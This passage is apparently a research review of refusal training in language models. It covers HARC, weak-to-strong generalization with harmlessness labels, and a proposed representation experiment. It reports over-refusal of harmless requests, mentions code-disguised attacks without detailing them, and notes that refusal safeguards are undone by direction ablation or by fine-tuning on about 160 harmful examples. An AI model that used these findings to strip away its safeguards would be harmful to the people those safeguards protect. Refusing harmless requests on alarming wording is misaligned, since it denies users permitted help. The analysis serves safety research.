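*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* reports that more varied refusal openings in the training data can spread refusal over more dimensions and make it harder to remove by ablating one direction. Some of the structure that seems natural to refusal may therefore come from how uniformly developers write their refusal examples.

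### Where coupling fails

HARC helped least against requests disguised as code, whose activations resembled those of harmless prompts along both directions. It lowered the attack score only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen2.5-7B, while ordinary fine-tuning raised the score in both models. Chua and colleagues argue that the method can only amplify a harm signal the model already has, and that activations at a right angle to both directions give the loss almost no signal to amplify.

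That explanation doesn't fit the loss function. For an activation $h$ with cosine $p$ to a fixed direction, the size of the gradient of the cosine is

$$\left\|\nabla_h\, p\right\| = \frac{\sqrt{1-p^2}}{\|h\|},$$

which is largest when $p = 0$. A harmful prompt with no harm signal would therefore get a strong push toward the harmfulness direction. The more likely problem is that the training data contained few or no requests disguised as code, and the model did not generalize to them from plainly worded ones. Chua and colleagues suggest including such attacks when computing the directions. Adding them to the training prompts would show whether HARC can create a harm signal as well as strengthen one.

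The reduction in over-refusal didn't carry over to larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, HARC lowered the mean attack score from 0.618 to 0.064, but XSTest refusals rose from 0.048 to 0.065 and CoCoNot refusals from 0.020 to 0.074. Qwen2.5-72B also refused more on both tests, with CoCoNot refusals rising from 0.027 to 0.148. The researchers report no results for ordinary fine-tuning at this size, so HARC may still cause less over-refusal than ordinary fine-tuning would.

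Modest further training also undoes HARC. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the HARC-protected Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples, it returned to the original model's behavior after about 160 examples, roughly as quickly as a model with ordinary refusal training. Circuit Breakers, a method that alters the representations of harmful inputs more broadly, partly resisted this fine-tuning up to about 400 examples. The researchers attribute HARC's weakness to its narrow target, which also helps it preserve the model's other abilities. They did not measure harm signals after the fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the model still judged requests to be harmful when it stopped refusing them, as appeared to happen in Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

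## What weak harmlessness labels would teach a stronger model

Refusal training and HARC both need prompts correctly labeled as harmful or harmless. Labeling them correctly becomes harder as models improve. A rater who knows no chemistry may label a request for one step of a dangerous synthesis as harmless, and a small model that labels data for a larger one will make mistakes that the larger one would not. These are called weak labels. They come from a supervisor less capable than the student (the model trained on them), so some are wrong.

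A student that judges harm better than its supervisor could learn from weak labels either to refuse whatever it judges harmful or to refuse the same prompts as the supervisor, mistakes included. In the first case, it would often be right where the supervisor was wrong. The two students would behave the same way on every prompt the supervisor labels correctly, so a test containing only those prompts would not tell them apart.

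### Weak-to-strong generalization

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) proposed a way to study this problem with existing models. People supervising a future superhuman model would be its weak supervisors, so they used a small language model to stand in for the people. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those weak labels. To find out how well the larger model could have done, they also fine-tuned a separate copy of the larger model on correct labels, which they called the strong ceiling.

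The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the accuracies of the three models:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 70 percent, the student 80 and the ceiling 90, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR. Weak-to-strong generalization means that the student does better than its supervisor.

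Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language classification tasks, the PGR was above 20 percent even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50 percent for the largest students. The PGR was usually about 10 percent and almost never above 20 percent for reward modeling, in which a model predicts which of several chatbot replies people prefer. Reward modeling is the closest to harmlessness training of the tasks they tried.

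A high PGR doesn't show that the student used its own understanding of harm. Suppose a rule that labels prompts as harmful when their wording is alarming is right for 90 percent of prompts. A supervisor follows this rule but flips 10 percent of its labels at random, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. A student that learns the rule and ignores the random flips scores 90 percent. If the ceiling is 98 percent, the PGR is 0.5, although the student has used only the wording to label the prompts.

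### The argument from what the student already knows

Burns and colleagues had a reason to expect more than this. A strong pretrained model should already represent the things its developers care about, so the supervisor only has to draw out what the model knows. Applied to harmlessness, the argument has four steps:

1. The stronger model already has a harm judgment.
2. Weak labels agree with this judgment most of the time.
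3. Training strengthens features the model already has before it builds new ones.
4. The trained model's refusals will therefore depend on its harm judgment.

Most of the evidence for a harm judgment comes from chat models that had already learned to refuse. There is less evidence for one in a student that has only been pretrained. Reblitz-Richardson found that a representation of moral content forms early in OLMo-3's pretraining, but did not track the harm direction. Some of the apparent evidence from probes also reflects wording rather than harm.

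A defender of the argument can reply that pretraining text is full of descriptions of crimes and their victims. Burns and colleagues call this kind of exposure pretraining leakage and list it as a weakness of their experiments, because it may make a model's knowledge artificially easy to draw out. A model with this exposure is likely to judge burglary or phishing harmful. It is less likely to recognize new kinds of harm that few people have written about, and a weak supervisor is especially likely to mislabel those.

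### When labels fit two rules

Useful weak labels will agree with harm most of the time. The trouble is that they may agree with something else even more often.

Suppose there are 1,000 training prompts, and 100 of them have misleading wording. Some of these are harmless but sound alarming, such as a question about killing a Python process, and others are harmful but politely phrased. A rule based on wording labels the other 900 correctly. The supervisor mislabels 80 of the 1,000 prompts.

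Suppose first that the supervisor's only errors come from following the wording on 80 of the misleading prompts. A student that labels by harm then matches 920 of the supervisor's labels, while one that labels by wording matches 980, made up of the 900 labels on ordinary prompts and the 80 errors.

Now suppose the supervisor makes 80 errors at random. Labeling by harm still matches 920 labels. On average, 72 of the errors fall on ordinary prompts, so labeling by wording matches only 828 labels there. The other 8 fall on misleading prompts, where the wrong label is the one wording predicts. Labeling by wording therefore matches about 836 labels in total.

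| | Errors caused by wording | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Labels that match harm | 920 | 920 |
| Labels that match wording | 980 | About 836 |

Labels from two equally accurate supervisors can therefore favor different rules. The same is true of the cross-entropy loss that training reduces. If a student applies one rule to every prompt with the best fixed level of confidence, the harm rule has an average loss of 0.28 in both cases. The wording rule has a lower loss of 0.10 when wording causes the supervisor's errors, and a higher loss of 0.45 when the errors are random.

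The point at which the advantage changes sides is simple to work out. Let there be $N$ prompts, of which $M$ have misleading wording, and let the supervisor make $E$ errors, of which $k$ fall on misleading prompts. Then

$$\text{matches with harm} = N - E,$$

$$\text{matches with wording} = N - M - E + 2k.$$

Wording fits the labels better than harm does whenever the supervisor mislabels more than half of the prompts whose wording misleads ($2k > M$). The total number of errors doesn't matter. If a supervisor makes 60 errors, all on misleading prompts, it is 94 percent accurate, but 960 of its labels match wording and 940 match harm. If it makes 200 random errors, it is 80 percent accurate, but 800 labels match harm and about 740 match wording. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide for choosing a supervisor, and the error rate on misleading prompts is a better one.

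The example assumes that if a student doesn't use its harm judgment to decide what to refuse, it bases its refusals on wording. Some evidence supports this, as chat models refused alarmingly worded XSTest questions that they represented as harmless. But such a student's refusals could also depend on a request's topic, its length or some representation of what the supervisor would say. The example also allows the student only two rules, but a large model could combine its harm judgment with learned exceptions and match nearly all 1,000 labels.

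### What happens when the errors have a pattern

Burns and colleagues tested the effect of error patterns on language tasks, although not on harmlessness. They flipped enough correct labels to match a weak model's error rate, choosing them at random in one version and from the longest prompts in another. PGR varied widely despite the equal error rates. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but they quickly learned errors that followed prompt length.

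A simpler experiment used linear classifiers on a language model's activations for a set of science questions. The supervisor had only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly, and it improved little on them. When random label flips replaced the supervisor's errors at the same overall accuracy, the student did substantially better than the labels it was trained on.

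More data would not necessarily fix systematic errors in the weak labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified statistical model in which the pretrained model already has the right concepts and only needs to change how often it uses each one. This is close to assuming that the stronger model can already judge harm. Even so, training on biased weak labels in this setting does not converge to the right answers as the number of labels grows, even if the pretrained model revises the labels first. The paper constructs a procedure that does converge, but describes it as idealized and perhaps impractical for real tasks.

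### Which existing feature training strengthens

A chat model's response to alarming words and its tendency to refuse both fit harmlessness labels, as does its judgment of harm. Training may strengthen existing features first, but that doesn't explain why it would strengthen the harm judgment in particular.

One reply is that capable models have difficulty copying a weaker model's mistakes. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students reproduced the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students, even though training rewarded matching its labels. If this trend continues, a much stronger student might learn more easily from its own judgment of harm than from its supervisor's mistakes.

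The students still copied some errors. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 80 of 100 examples and a student agrees with it on 88, the student must share at least 8 of the supervisor's 20 errors. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, accuracy on the reward modeling task often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once.

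Copying may also be easier for harmlessness than for the tasks in these experiments, because the students had not learned during pretraining to predict a small language model's answers. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, as Burns and colleagues point out, and people will write or check many of the safety labels. Recent pretraining text probably also contains many chatbot refusals, from which a model could learn what chatbots usually refuse.

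To test how much this might matter, the researchers made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt. The average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. This is an extreme case, since no real supervisor writes its answer into the prompt. But a supervisor that labels prompts by their alarming words is fairly similar, because those words are also in the prompt.

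Burns and colleagues also tried to discourage copying, using what they call an auxiliary confidence loss. It replaces each weak label with a mixture of that label and the student's own current answer:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,y_{\text{weak}} + \alpha\,\hat{y}_{\text{student}}.$$

Suppose harmful is 1, harmless is 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the supervisor labels a prompt harmless and the student thinks it is harmful, the target is 0.5, and the loss no longer penalizes the student more for disagreeing with the supervisor than for agreeing. This method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent with the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

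The confidence loss strengthens whatever the student already predicts. That helps if the student's answers come from its harm judgment, but if they come from wording, the loss will make the student more confident in answering by wording. When the prompt included the supervisor's answer, the loss raised the average performance gap recovered (PGR) only to 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

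More recent results on question answering also vary. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used GPT-2 to supervise Qwen-14B on three sets of questions.

| PGR | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.0% | 3.9% | 21.4% |
| With the confidence loss | 61.0% | −10.8% | 27.5% |
| Selective method | 64.8% | 14.9% | 35.2% |

On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no reading questions, the student trained with the confidence loss was less accurate than its supervisor. The selective method trains the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. When it probably does, its own answer replaces the weak label. The method adjusts the remaining weak labels using the labels of similar questions. To train this predictor, Lang and colleagues needed correct answers from another dataset. A version for harmlessness would also need some prompts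 with trustworthy labels, ideally including some with misleading wording.

### Knowing more without acting on it

The last step of the argument goes from having a harm judgment to using it, and it can fail even if the others hold. Burns and colleagues compared how well the correct answer could be read from a student's final-layer activations before and after training on weak labels. These are average accuracies on some of the language tasks:

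| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe with correct labels on the original model | 72% |
| Probe with correct labels after fine-tuning on weak labels | 78% |
| Full fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

Training on imperfect labels made the correct answer easier to decode. This supports the hopeful argument because it means the student's harm judgment doesn't have to be fully formed before training.

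But the probe was also noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned student's own answers, so the student's activations contained information that its answers did not fully reflect. Burns and colleagues connect this to Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), who found that a model trained on biased labels can give very biased answers and still represent the correct concept well.

Weak harmlessness labels might improve a student's judgment of harm while teaching it to repeat the supervisor's mistakes in its refusals. Similarly, after harmful fine-tuning, models began to accept harmful requests even though the harm scores of those requests hardly changed. In that case, a probe for harmfulness would become more accurate with training, so its accuracy would not reveal the faulty refusals.

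One way around this is to train the student on weak labels first and then fit a probe to a small set of trusted labels, similar to a two-stage approach that Burns and colleagues suggest. The probe could be good at detecting harmful requests, but it would not change which requests the student refuses.

### Three kinds of harmlessness label

The labels discussed so far are attached to prompts. Developers also train models on transcripts of replies that refuse or comply, and on pairs of replies with the better one marked. A student model can learn to fit either kind of data with or without using its own judgment of harm.

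| Weak label | Fitting it through the harm judgment | Fitting it another way |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt marked harmful or harmless | Report the harm judgment | Go by wording, or by whether the model would refuse |
| Transcript that refuses or complies | Refuse what it judges harmful | Refuse on the same cues as the supervisor |
| Preferred reply | Choose the reply that does less harm | Choose the reply that contains refusal phrases |

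Labeling prompts is the most direct way to teach a model to recognize harm. But a chat model's activations at the last template token mainly reflect whether it is about to refuse, so a classifier that reads this token could rely on that signal instead of harmfulness. A student trained only on prompt labels could also learn to classify requests almost perfectly and still refuse the same ones as before, because it was never trained on its replies.

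Training on transcripts directly teaches the student to refuse. If every refusal opens with the same apology, the student can learn when to apologize from any feature that predicts which prompts get the apology. In the comparison with HARC, ordinary fine-tuning on such examples made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more of XSTest's harmless questions.

Refusals that include an explanation might teach a student model more than standard refusals. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes training pretrained models on replies that explain what is harmful about a request and suggest an alternative. An instruction-tuned model writes these replies, which vary much more in wording than standard refusals. The student has to use information about each request's topic to predict an explanation about fraud for one request and about weapons for another.

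A student trained to explain its refusals could still rely on a prompt's topic rather than its harmfulness. It could learn to write about violence whenever a prompt contains "kill", and then confidently explain why it refuses to kill a Python process. If a weak supervisor writes the explanations, its mistaken refusals will come with reasons. The student might then learn to describe harmless requests as harmful, which could damage its harm judgment more than learning to give a bare apology would.

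The student can learn to produce preferred replies without judging the request. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes this problem in guard models, which classify prompts and replies as harmful or harmless. In two of their training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, replies to harmful prompts that contained refusal phrases were almost always labeled "unharmful". A guard can therefore learn to treat those phrases as a sign of safety. A guard trained on Aegis2 was much less vulnerable, so the problem depends on the data.

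The student could learn the same shortcut from preference data if the better reply to a harmful request is usually a refusal. The shortcut would cause errors on replies like those Tian and colleagues collected, most of which opened with a refusal and then gave harmful content. Adding pairs in which the request is harmless and the refusal is the worse reply would weaken the shortcut. The student would then have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, although it could again do so by their wording.

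### Experiments with weak harmlessness labels

In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) had GPT-2 small label prompts as safe or unsafe, then trained GPT-2 medium on those labels. The dataset had 6,421 unsafe prompts from two safety collections, AdvBench and S-Eval, and 5,047 safe ones. The collections had too few safe prompts, so the researchers had ChatGPT write a list of them.

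| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.181 |
| Several supervisors voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.174 |

The student did slightly better than its supervisor. Combining several supervisors by vote made both the labels and the student more accurate, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell because the supervisors improved more than the student. In one published example, both the supervisor and the student failed to recognize an unsafe prompt and responded to it. This is consistent with the student copying its supervisor's errors, but it is only one example.

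These results give little information about harm recognition. The unsafe prompts came from safety collections and many of the safe ones from a chatbot, so style alone could separate much of the data. GPT-2 medium is also a weak student by current standards and may not have a useful representation of harm to elicit.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether a student would write less toxic text than its supervisor. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. They report a PGR of 0.373, but their formula gives 0.627. The published figure is the share of the gap the student did not recover.

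Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used CAI-Harmless, a dataset in which each prompt has a preferred reply and a rejected one. They used 4,000 examples to fine-tune models on the correct preferences, another 4,000 for weak labels and the rest for testing. The models came from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and the largest had between 1 and 2 billion parameters. Each model scored both replies, and its answer counted as correct if the preferred reply scored higher.

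Students learned more from better supervisors. Training the students for longer, so that they fitted the weak labels more closely, lowered their accuracy. GPT-2-XL eventually did worse than its supervisor, GPT-2-Base, which was right 90.95 percent of the time. If GPT-2-XL had copied its supervisor perfectly, the two models would have been equally accurate, so it must also have learned errors of its own, perhaps from accidental features of the 4,000 examples.

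Yao and colleagues derived a bound that explains part of this. Let $d$ be the average KL divergence between two sets of predictions, $F^*$ the correct answers, $F_w$ the supervisor and $F_{sw}$ the student. For some constant $C$,

$$\left|\,d(F^*,F_{sw}) - d(F^*,F_w)\,\right| \le C\sqrt{d(F_w,F_{sw})}.$$

The left side is the difference between the student's error and the supervisor's. The right side shrinks as the student agrees more with the supervisor. A student can therefore do much better than its supervisor only if it disagrees with the labels, and training on those labels reduces disagreement. The bound also allows the student to do worse.

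Pythia-70M, the smallest model in the study with 70 million parameters, chose the preferred reply 92.45 percent of the time after training on correct labels. A model this small probably has little understanding of harm, so its success suggests that simple features of the replies are enough to identify most of the preferred ones. If so, a student could do well on CAI-Harmless by recognizing the tone of an acceptable reply.

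*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment with Llama-family models. Weak models relabeled two sets of human preferences between replies, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. The researchers trained supervisors and students through either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They then looked for cases in which the student was confidently wrong (it gave the better reply a confidence score below 0.25) and the supervisor was unsure (its score was between 0.25 and 0.75). The table gives these cases as a share of all the student's errors.

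| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

With the same supervisor and dataset, students trained through reinforcement learning always had a higher share of errors on cases where the supervisor had no firm view than fine-tuned students did. These errors are unlikely to be simple copies of the supervisor's. The student may have extended a mistaken rule to these cases, which would be a different failure from acting on its own harm judgment or imitating the supervisor.

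Osooli and colleagues call these cases "blind-spot deception", but the measure uses only confidence and error, so it is not evidence of intent to deceive. They also found that the share was higher in students whose confidence scores varied more (a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight settings). This may be partly because a wider spread puts more scores below the cutoff. If scores center on 0.5, a student with a standard deviation of 0.12, about the lowest in the study, will seldom have scores below 0.25, while one with a standard deviation of 0.30, about the highest, often will.

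*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) used a different kind of weak supervision on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The researchers first undid the models' safety training by fine-tuning them on harmful questions and answers. The models then improved over repeated rounds in which automated classifiers judged their replies to new attacks. Safety rose by 41.2 percent on attack datasets and 35 percent on another test.

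No weaker model taught a stronger one here, so the experiment doesn't test weak-to-strong generalization. The result is also hard to interpret because the models had first undergone harmful fine-tuning. The later training may have reconnected refusal to a harm judgment that survived this fine-tuning, or it may equally have taught the models new cues for refusing, and the published gains are consistent with both explanations.

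These experiments all evaluated the models' outputs. Accuracy, toxicity and confidence cannot show whether weak labels changed the student's judgment of harm, its tendency to refuse, or its response to some feature of the wording. Distinguishing these requires measuring the student's internal representations.

### An experiment that could decide the question

The tools in earlier sections are enough to run such a test on an open-weight model. Zhao and colleagues suggest tracking the harmfulness representation through training to see how safety mechanisms form, and the same measurements would work during training on weak labels.

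The student should be a chat model with only light refusal training, so that it has a refusal direction to measure but still makes mistakes. Researchers would first compute its harmfulness direction from matched pairs of requests with trusted labels. They would then train three copies of the student on the same prompts, one with correct labels, one with random label errors, and one with the same number of errors on prompts with misleading wording. Harmful requests marked harmless should make up the same proportion of both sets of errors. Otherwise one copy might simply learn to refuse more often than the other.

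Training could have three outcomes. The student's refusals may depend on its harm judgment. Its harm judgment may be intact, but its refusals may depend on how requests are worded. Or training may have changed the harm judgment itself, so that the student represents harmless requests that sound alarming as harmful. The table shows the results to expect under each outcome for the student trained on errors caused by wording.

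| Measurement | Refusal uses the harm judgment | Refusal follows wording | Harm judgment now follows wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politely worded harmful request | Refuses | Complies | Complies |
| Harmless request with alarming words | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harm score | Matches true harm | Matches true harm | Matches wording |
| Refusal score | Matches true harm | Matches wording | Matches wording |
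| Answer when asked whether a request could cause harm | Correct | Correct | Follows wording |
| Subtracting the harmfulness direction from refused requests | Fewer refusals | Little change | Fewer refusals |

The student makes the same refusal mistakes in the last two outcomes, so its refusals alone can't distinguish them. The outcomes differ in the student's harm score, its answer to the question about harm, and the effect of subtracting the harmfulness direction. Fixing a student whose harm judgment is intact might require only better training in when to refuse.

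The prompts that the student gets wrong are the most useful ones for testing the two scores, because they are mismatched and a harm score that matches their true labels can't merely reflect refusal. Researchers should calculate the scores with both the original centers and new ones, since training can rotate a representation without destroying it. Zhao and colleagues caution that zero may not be the best threshold for separating the clusters, so testing whether harmful prompts generally score higher than harmless ones would be safer than counting how many score above zero.

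The test should include kinds of harm absent from training. For example, researchers could leave out fraud, then test the student on requests for help committing fraud and on harmless questions about how fraud works. A student that refuses both has learned to avoid the topic. If the two sets are worded similarly, one that refuses only the harmful requests has probably applied a judgment it already had.

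Two steering experiments would provide the causal evidence. Reply inversion would test whether the harmfulness direction still represents harm after training, and subtracting that direction from the model's activations on refused requests would test whether refusal depends on it. Both need random directions of equal length as controls.

Comparing only two patterns of error would not show how strongly the student is biased toward one rule. Researchers could measure this by keeping the total at 80 errors in 1,000 prompts and varying how many fall on the 100 misleading ones, from 8 to 80. A student that simply learns whichever rule fits the labels better should switch from judging by harm to judging by wording when about 50 of the errors fall on misleading prompts. A switch only at 70 would indicate a bias toward judging by harm that is strong enough to outweigh a better fit, while a switch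 at 30 would indicate a bias toward wording. Repeating the test with larger students would show whether the bias toward judging by harm grows with capability, as the hopeful argument implies.
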